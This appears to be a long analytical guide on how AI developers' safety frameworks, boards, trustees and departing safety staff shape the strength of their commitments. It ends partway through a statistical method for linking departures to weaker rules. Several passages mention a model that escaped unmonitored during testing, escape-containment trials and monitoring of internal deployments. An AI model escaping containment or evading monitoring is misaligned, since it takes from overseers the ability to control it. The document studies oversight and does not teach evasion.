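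Another mistake is to treat a new promise as equal to the one it replaced because both concern the same danger. Anthropic can warn the public about a model in a Risk Report, but a pause would have kept the model from them. Similarly, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. This makes clear that Anthropic is free to pause, but it has promised only to consider doing so.

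Whether a revision weakened a commitment can also depend on which earlier version it is compared with. Under version 2.2, ordinary staff saw summaries of safety reports and a smaller group saw nearly complete versions. Version 3.0 gave every employee with regular clearance the full Risk Report. Version 3.4 limits the full report to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted one, because Anthropic was growing and some information was too sensitive to share widely. Version 3.4 is therefore weaker than 3.0 on this point but stronger than 2.2. For a departure in June 2026, the relevant comparison is between versions 3.3 and 3.4. An account of how the whole policy has changed since 2023 needs to cover every version in between.

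Even after careful reading, it will stay unclear whether some revisions weakened a commitment. Anthropic has redefined its automated research threshold repeatedly since February 2026. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double the rate expected without AI's help and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The new definition adds a way to cross the threshold, but a slowdown from other causes can now hide acceleration due to AI, and Anthropic says it would not count such a case. Whether the new threshold is higher or lower depends on how AI research develops.

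### Revisions that tightened the rules

The procedure should find improvements as readily as losses. Version 3.2 of the RSP, for example, strengthened the outside check by giving the Trust its powers over outside review, and it came with no visible concession. Until then, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic also promised to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, which it had done in its previous report without being required to.

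OpenAI has so far done only the first half of this. In August 2026, it attributed the urgency of its new safeguards to the Hugging Face breach, the evidence about Astra and its own rapid research progress in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would apply safeguards earlier in development, strengthen them when it scaled up the later stages of training, and devote more computing power to understanding how its models reason. By November, in addition to the safety review between stages, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal deployment that used tools. It also had its strongest models try to escape their own containment.

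These measures are stronger than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in their scope and in the safeguard they require. Version 2 calls for protection against misbehaving models inside OpenAI mainly when a model is rated High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it on a large scale. The new monitoring also has a clearer threshold, since staff can compare a model with GPT-5.6 Sol more easily than they can decide what counts as Critical.

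The November rules are less binding than a framework would be, since OpenAI has set them out only in a post. When version 3 of the Preparedness Framework appears, it should therefore be compared both with version 2 and with what OpenAI was already doing in November 2026. Version 3 could be stricter than version 2 and still promise less than OpenAI had been doing, for example by permitting live internet access during training or leaving out the review between stages.

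## How changes in boards and trustees affect oversight of a framework

When a comparison shows that a revision weakened a commitment, the next question is who could have stopped it. A board of directors oversees the officers who write and apply a framework, and Anthropic also has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Depending on the company, these bodies approve amendments, overrule decisions to release a model, or demand reports from management.

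A board's power to reverse a decision is harder to use than a power to approve one. Anthropic's board must approve amendments, so management has to bring the text to the directors. OpenAI's board may only reverse decisions, so its directors have to hear of a decision in time, know enough to doubt it, and be willing to confront the chief executive. Directors who joined recently or who work for the chief executive will probably make less use of either power.

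### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had only six members by November 2023, because three had left earlier that year without being replaced. The six were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 17 the last four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, the new chair, joined him.

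People still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed to the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Both accounts could be right, since directors can stop trusting what they are told about safety without thinking that any particular product is dangerous.

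Less than four weeks after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, which let the board reverse release decisions. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers had joined under the deal that restored Altman, whom they might have to overrule. The board had just lost Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Toner, an independent director who studied AI policy. It had also just seen Altman reinstated after directors used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, without the support of staff and investors.

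The crisis does not explain the changes in version 2 of the framework. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who made up the board for the first version, were all still directors when OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025. Altman had rejoined the board in March 2024, and several new directors had also joined.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, eleven days after the press reported the end of Superalignment. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Altman, as chief executive, was helping to review his own company's safeguards. Five of OpenAI's technical leaders also sat on the committee, including Madry, Weng and Schulman. By mid-November Madry had changed jobs, and Weng and Schulman had left the company.

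In September 2024 OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined them. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were resolved.

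The committee remained part of the nonprofit after OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, when the commercial business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for the restructuring. The committee can order safeguards or halt a release even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

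A halt of this kind depends on the agreement with the attorneys general, not on the text of the Preparedness Framework, so a softer version 3 of the framework would not affect it. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so the company could go public at a good price. Someone who tracks only the framework would miss such a change.

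Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit board and the committee in early September 2026, three weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He is also a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. This non-voting role seems to fit another of Delaware's conditions, which called for at least two nonprofit directors from outside the corporation's board within a year.

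After the restructuring, the committee consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, so Christiano is its fifth member if none of them has left since. Two of the five do machine learning research. When the committee began, the only members who did were OpenAI staff. Unusually, this change of membership during a rewrite gives some reason to expect a stricter text, although the committee does not draft the framework and Christiano is only one of its members.

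The committee also needs information from staff. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies oversee safety. They wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is true, the committee will have to rely more on what management chooses to report, as Toner complained the 2023 board had to do.

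### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 mainly to choose directors. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By October 2026 that number was four out of seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's charter, lists the other three directors as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elect. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

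The trust has no vote on changes to the RSP, so it influences the text mainly through the directors it elects. Version 3 does give it a binding say on some releases, because both the trust and the board must approve any Risk Report in which comparison with competitors plays a "major role". Anthropic does not say in the policy who decides whether a comparison was that important. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see the report first, so they probably decide. However, the trust receives every approved report and could object afterwards.

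Under the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the trust will elect and remove a majority of the board after the stock market listing but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The warning is about money, but someone worried about safety may be reassured that the trust need not put share prices first. They will also want to know who can overrule the trust.

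Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* is that the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees side with them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who stays has one vote in Founder LLC. Amodei and Kaplan, the two people who propose changes to the RSP, are both founders, so they would have two of the seven votes in a company that can help overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also expects control to pass to the trust once enough founders have left. Founder departures could then strengthen the outside check, whereas people usually fear that senior departures will weaken oversight.

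In October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust operates under provisions Anthropic has not disclosed. According to loops, these include the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might require the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors also had a power of termination, which OpenAI's investors lack.

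### Who the trustees have been

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who runs RAND; Kanika Bahl; Zach Robinson; Neil Buddy Shah; and Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, when he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only Shah remains, as chair. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees in October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, who joined in July; and Stubbs. One seat was empty.

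That seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Kahn confirms that he was a trustee until he took his executive post in August 2026. He had joined the trust in January, so he was in office for all five versions from 3.0 to 3.4. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company, but he went from overseeing management to working for it within two months of version 3.4. If he and Anthropic had begun to discuss the job before July 8, the company was consulting a future employee on its safety policy.

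Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. Christiano was the only founding trustee known for technical work on alignment, and nobody with that background has replaced him. Stubbs may have the closest skills, since he has spent his career judging what conclusions uncertain measurements can support, and assessing a Risk Report requires much the same judgment. But he is still new to the subject, and his one-year term may give him only two or three reports to learn from.

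### Checking who approved a revision

The following steps show whether a change in a board or trust could have made a revision easier to pass:

1. Find the date on which the body approved the revision, or the date it took effect if the approval date is unknown.
2. List everyone who was a member on that date, and note any empty seats.
3. Write down when each person joined, what they know about AI safety, and what ties they have to management, including any job they took there later.
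4. Do the same for the previous version and see who was there both times.
5. Look up how the body breaks a tie.

For version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the pause commitment, the list looks like this.

| Member on February 24, 2026 | Joined | AI safety background | Tie to management | In post for version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, director | 2021 | Research | Chief executive | Yes |
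| Daniela Amodei, director | 2021 | Managed safety teams at OpenAI | President | Yes |
| Yasmin Razavi, director | 2023 | None known | Represents investors | Yes |
| Jay Kreps, director | 2024 | None known | None known | Yes |
| Reed Hastings, director | Late May 2025 | None known | None known | No |
| Chris Liddell, director | February 2026 | None known | None known | No |
| Neil Buddy Shah, trustee | 2023 | None known | None known | Yes |
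| Richard Fontaine, trustee | June 2025 | National security | None known | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, trustee | January 2026 | AI policy | Executive from August 2026 | No |

Bahl and Robinson had left the trust by October 2026. If they were still trustees in February, the trust had more continuity than the table shows.

Four of the six directors were also on the board for version 2.2, so board turnover is a poor explanation for the removal of the pause commitment. But two of those four were executives, one of whom was proposing the change, and Liddell had been a director for less than two weeks. Kreps and Shah were the people best placed to challenge the proposal from outside the company, and Shah could only be consulted.

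By the summer, one unfilled seat had left the trust without the board majority that the prospectus describes. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, had joined in April, so the trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive breaks ties, according to loops. If the same rule applied in July, the Amodeis and Razavi could have passed version 3.4 against all three of the trust's directors, though nothing suggests that the board split.

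### What the record proves about approvals

In 2023 Anthropic announced that its board had approved the first RSP. This approval is self-reported, and the announcement did not give its date, the vote or any names. For later versions, the policy requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, but the changelog in version 3.4 lists only the changes and their effective dates. Outsiders have to infer that the directors approved version 3.0 and that the trustees gave their views. These inferences are reasonable, but they don't show whether anyone objected.

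OpenAI's record is thinner because its directors don't have to vote on an amendment or take any other action. If the Safety and Security Committee is silent after a revision, that could mean it agreed or that it never discussed the change. For version 3, an outsider should look for a dated statement that the committee reviewed the text before publication, and compare the date with the committee's membership.

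Outsiders can establish changes in membership more easily than votes. A company listed on an American exchange generally has to report within four business days when a director resigns or joins, so changes to Anthropic's board will be easier to track after its listing. The rule probably does not cover trustees, who are not directors, so outsiders might depend on Anthropic to announce it if Shah left.

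## How to weigh what departing safety staff say

Boards and trustees seldom publish their deliberations, so outsiders usually learn that someone objected to a decision only when that person leaves and talks about it. Former staff can therefore explain much that is missing from a framework's text. But only some of them speak, few can show documents, and several now work for competitors. Six questions help judge how far to believe a particular claim.

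1. Did the person have first-hand access? The head of a team knows what it asked for and received, but may only be guessing why executives refused.
2. Is the claim specific enough to check? It helps if the person names a promise, a test, a model or a date.
3. Did the person make the claim before leaving? A memo from that time cannot reflect a grievance or a job that came later.
4. Does a document or a second witness support it? A colleague who heard the story from the first witness doesn't count.
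5. What does the person gain or lose by speaking? Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere, though sincere people can be wrong.
6. What did the company reply? A detailed denial should lower confidence in the claim, but silence or an answer to some other charge should not.

A company's flat denial of a former employee's claim can be false. A former OpenAI employee disclosed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft denied this and later admitted it, as Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a 2024 letter to Altman.

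A former employee may allege that the company broke an obligation, that its culture is careless or that its strategy is wrong. An outsider can test a claim about an obligation by comparing the promise with what the company did. A claim about culture needs evidence from many incidents. A disagreement about strategy may be well informed even if the company has kept all its promises.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

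After resigning in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also made the narrower claim that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which he was in a position to know as co-leader of Superalignment.

Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work supported the narrower claim. They said the team never received close to the promised 20 percent, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the share at 1 to 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware.

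However, the four-year promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk in the fourth year. An allocation of 1 to 2 percent would break the promise on the first two readings but be consistent with the third. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so it could not have received the bulk later.

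OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that the 20 percent was for safety work across the whole company. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which introduced the new team and dedicated the computing power to its work. The claim that OpenAI broke an obligation is therefore well supported, though nobody has published the budget figures that would settle it.

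The sources disagreed about what caused the shortage of computing power. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, and sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure computing power for it. That would be a clear case of a leadership change weakening a commitment. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, when Sutskever was still there. Both accounts could be partly right, in which case his absence explains only why the shortage got worse.

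Leike joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him an interest in damaging OpenAI's reputation. Dario Amodei has a larger one because he runs Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account of how Amodei, then at OpenAI, negotiated over its deal with Microsoft. He wanted to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, and Altman says he doesn't remember this.

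Because Amodei is a rival, his account is worth checking against documents, which should exist in this case. The contract would show whether Microsoft had that power. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos that Amodei and Sutskever compiled as OpenAI staff. If Amodei wrote his notes at the time, he did so before he had a competing company to promote.

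### Adler and Brundage on OpenAI in 2025

Steven Adler worked on dangerous capability evaluations at OpenAI and left in late 2024. When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework the following April, he wrote on X that the company's list of changes did not mention that it no longer promised to test fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular task. In 2023 OpenAI had written that it would evaluate versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Version 2 requires tests on a model that rarely refuses requests, which is a weaker test of what a determined attacker could achieve.

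Adler took no part in drafting version 2, but anyone can check his claim by reading the two texts. He also said he was glad OpenAI had updated the framework, which makes him look less like someone searching for faults. Days earlier he had told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not following through on its promise to test customized models. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had broken that promise, because the answer depended on which tests it had run.

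When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He had advised the company on AGI readiness. He was not accusing OpenAI of breaking a promise, since it had not promised to be ready by then.

In March 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, an early language model released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse, by presenting that caution as a product of outdated thinking. Brundage had worked on the release and said it was consistent with the gradual approach OpenAI claimed to follow. He worried that the company was putting the burden of proof on people who raise concerns. Readers can check the history against OpenAI's posts from 2019, but the worry about the burden of proof is a disagreement about strategy. He may have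 noticed a real shift in attitude, because a month later OpenAI released version 2 of the framework, which required that a danger be plausible and measurable before the company would track it.

### Two complaints about culture

Of the people who made these statements, David Robinson was the best placed to judge, since he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop new science before building much more capable systems.

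Robinson had expressed a milder version of this view while he still worked at OpenAI. According to Mint, he wrote the month before he left that the company was changing significantly but that he did not know whether it was changing fast enough. So he does not seem to have adopted the view after a quarrel over his exit. OpenAI replied that it pauses when it needs to, which addresses whether the company can stop, but Robinson's complaint was mostly about how it works between pauses.

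Robinson framed the problem as one of culture, which can be checked against specific incidents. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes one from a letter by twenty House Democrats. According to the lawmakers, who cite The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The reported warning is specific and predates the breach. The account reaches the public at third hand, but OpenAI has admitted that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

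California's November 16, 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI supports departing staff's claims less than it seems to. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the breach the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But his office may have formed that view partly from the same departures and press reports, so it is not clearly independent evidence. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has found, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. The case could still matter a great deal, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal messages.

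Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 is much harder to use. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He had led a safeguards team and must have seen a lot, but he did not describe a decision, a test or a provision. His words would fit almost any disappointment at work, so the letter is weak evidence of a protest against Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, which came soon afterwards.

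### Coxon and the speed of AI development

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading developers, including his earlier employer OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward more powerful models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. He reportedly left before his equity vested, which is good evidence that he meant it. But he was objecting to the race itself, and he could be right about the danger even if Anthropic was fully following the RSP.

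Many people who kept their jobs agreed with him. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, wrote that she was one of 1,386 signers of a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of staff at the leading developers. A petition like this is better evidence of what safety staff think about strategy than a resignation is, since it doesn't depend on who could afford to leave. But it doesn't help establish whether a company weakened a particular commitment.

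### Why some leavers speak and others don't

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement not to criticize the company or acknowledge that this clause existed. If they did either, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, and anyone who refused to sign would also lose it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that former staff could ask him to change their agreements, as Kahn reported. OpenAI later said it had reversed the policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

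Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million. Few people would do that over a minor complaint, so under the old terms probably only the most alarmed or the most financially secure spoke out. Silence from people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 therefore shows little about what they thought. The terms also make comparisons over time misleading, because public criticism from former staff would probably have increased after the reversal even if nothing else at OpenAI had changed.

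Former staff still had confidentiality duties after the reversal, and these push them toward general statements about culture, which are the hardest to check. A strict reader may then discount someone for being vague when they were only honoring a contract. It is fair to ask whether someone could have said more without revealing secrets. Adler could say more because he relied on published documents.

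People who leave satisfied rarely attract attention. John Schulman, who left OpenAI for Anthropic three months after Leike, said he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to it. His account is as first-hand as Leike's, and he had taken over from Leike as scientific lead on alignment. He had a reason to be polite to former colleagues, just as Leike may have had a reason to be harsh. Fortune (2024) mentioned Schulman alongside Sutskever and Leike in its account of OpenAI's loss of safety staff, but left out what he said about his reasons for leaving.

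Lists of departures also mix people who left for different reasons. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety, but two had reportedly been dismissed over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He thought the others had individually given up. Fortune (2024), which interviewed him, noted that he could not speak to the reasons for all the resignations.

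Reporters are more likely to cover a departing researcher who predicts catastrophe than one who found the work tolerable. It helps to list everyone who left a team in a given year and note who criticized the company, who defended it and who said nothing. If only two of fifteen spoke, they may be right, but readers can't assume they speak for the team.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, a few weeks after the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the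 risks they feared were not yet regulated.

They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not punish criticism related to risk, or enforce agreements that forbid it. It would set up an anonymous way for staff to reach its board, regulators and an independent expert body. It would support open criticism as long as staff protected trade secrets. Finally, it would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

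Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers called the company reckless without offering many details, and CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response published by a Northwestern University research center, complained that they wrote about agreements instead of dangers. These complaints are understandable but partly circular, since the signers were asking for the protection they would need to give details. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signers, separated trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under that distinction, a departing employee could describe a canceled test or an ignored objection without revealing how to build a model.

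California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that a company ignored its own framework may be reporting a violation. Someone who reports a careless culture has a weaker claim to protection unless that culture has created a specific danger.

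The act also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't give the same protection to disclosures to journalists or outside research groups. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, which should produce dated records from before an employee leaves, though outsiders may never see them.

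The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects former workers and contractors, and in some circumstances people who go public. It probably would not have helped most of the people in these disputes, because they worked in California.

### The three dismissals and later testimony

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 each gave a different account of why. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Mikita Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations.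 He had shared with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, a proposal on keeping AI reasoning visible. He says OpenAI had authorized the conversation and that he had removed company secrets, Hindustan Times reports.

Jasmine Wang says OpenAI gave a quite different reason, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and she had asked nearly a year earlier to have it removed. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

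OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed (NDTV, *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*). It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers know first-hand what OpenAI told them, and their accounts are fairly specific. But they can only infer its motive, and they have an obvious interest in an explanation that favors them. OpenAI knows its motive and holds the investigation file, but it has published nothing that an outsider could check. It may have legal reasons for discretion, as Mowshowitz concedes. Because the messages disappeared, neither side can point to a full record of the chats, which might have cleared the researchers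 or supported the company.

All three had posted about AI safety while still employed, and Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated this, so criticism on X alone is unlikely to have got them fired. The company seems more sensitive about contact with outsiders who understand its technology. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he said was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. Both episodes could be explained by strictness about leaks or by the use of leaks as a pretext. The claim that OpenAI fired the three for their safety work is plausible but so far unproven.

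The effect on other staff is the same whichever side is right, because they have to judge their own risk from what they can see. The researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This report is second-hand and the researchers have a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable. It would most likely discourage staff from writing down objections or taking them to an outside auditor while still employed, which is the most valuable kind of testimony. Later critics may then have only their memories to offer, which companies will find easier to dismiss.

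If OpenAI weakens a provision in version 3 of the Preparedness Framework and no employees object publicly, their silence will be weaker evidence of agreement than it would have been a year earlier. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and wanted answers by November 13. Clear written rules would also let outsiders tell whether a dismissed employee had broken one.

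## How to test whether departures lead to weaker commitments

Testimony from departing staff can suggest that an exit and a weaker rule are connected, but it rarely settles whether they are. An outsider can test the connection in four steps: date both events, calculate how often they would fall close together by chance, compare cases that lack the suspected pattern, and look for evidence that a particular person influenced a particular provision. The first two steps need only public dates and rule out many suspicions with little work.

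### Step 1: Date the decision as well as the publication

A departure can help cause a revision only if it happens before the company decides on the change. Companies publish revisions at the end of a long process, so the publication date is the wrong one to start from. It helps to look for when someone first pushed for the revision, when staff learned of it, and when the company decided on it. Companies almost never publish the decision date, so an outsider usually has to place it between the first push and the release.

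Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP shows how much the choice of date matters. If the change is dated to the policy's publication on February 24, 2026, Scandinaro and Sharma both appear to have left just before the company dropped its pause commitment. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so they left at the end of a year of drafting. He also showed people previews of the new policy and answered their questions before it came out. An employee could therefore have resigned over version 3.0 before the public knew it existed, and the policy would then have caused a departure that was reported first.

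If the search for a cause instead covers the six months before February 2025, the only known change among the people responsible for the RSP came in October 2024, when Kaplan replaced McCandlish. An argument that a leadership change weakened version 3.0 would then have to be about that handover.

No standard correction for the drafting lag will work, because the lag varies so much. Anthropic needed about twelve months for version 3.0 and at most 37 days for version 3.1. xAI finished its framework six months after its first draft. OpenAI had been rewriting its framework for at least three months by mid-November 2026.

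If nobody has said when drafting of a policy began, its text may help date the drafting, because a borrowed passage can't be older than its source. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI based its criteria for tracking a danger partly on a framework Meta published in February 2025. OpenAI must therefore still have been working on those criteria in the last two months or so before the April release.

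Departures also need to be dated carefully, because people often announce an exit weeks after deciding on it, and someone who has given notice may already have stopped arguing about policy. The best date to use is the last day the person had a say. For Quiñonero Candela, that date determines whether his departure counts as coming before or after OpenAI's revision.

### Step 2: Calculate how often chance would produce the pattern

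Suppose a company had *n* leadership changes in *T* months, scattered at random. A window of *w* months before any given revision will then contain *nw/T* changes on average. If the changes are independent and come at a steady rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, under which the chance of an empty window is e^(−*nw/T*). The chance that at least one change falls in the window is therefore

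1 − e^(−*nw/T*).

With nine leadership changes in 36 months, a six-month window contains 1.5 on average, and the chance of at least one is 78 percent. For a three-month window, the chance is 53 percent. Even if a company with that much turnover chose its policy revision dates at random, a revision would usually come shortly after a leadership change.

The result depends on which changes are counted, so the table gives a narrow and a wide count for each company. OpenAI's narrow count has seven changes among people who wrote or enforced the framework: Madry's reassignment and later exit, the exits of Weng, Heidecke and Robinson, Quiñonero Candela's move, and the disputed end of the Preparedness team. The wide count adds the end of the Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and the three dismissals of 2026, which count as one change because they happened together. Anthropic's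 narrow count has only the change of Responsible Scaling Officer and Sharma's resignation. Its wide count adds Schulman, Scandinaro, Clark, Cuéllar and Coxon.

| Company and period | Changes counted | Chance of at least one in the 3 months before a random date | In the 6 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to November 2026 (35 months) | 7 (narrow) | 45% | 70% |
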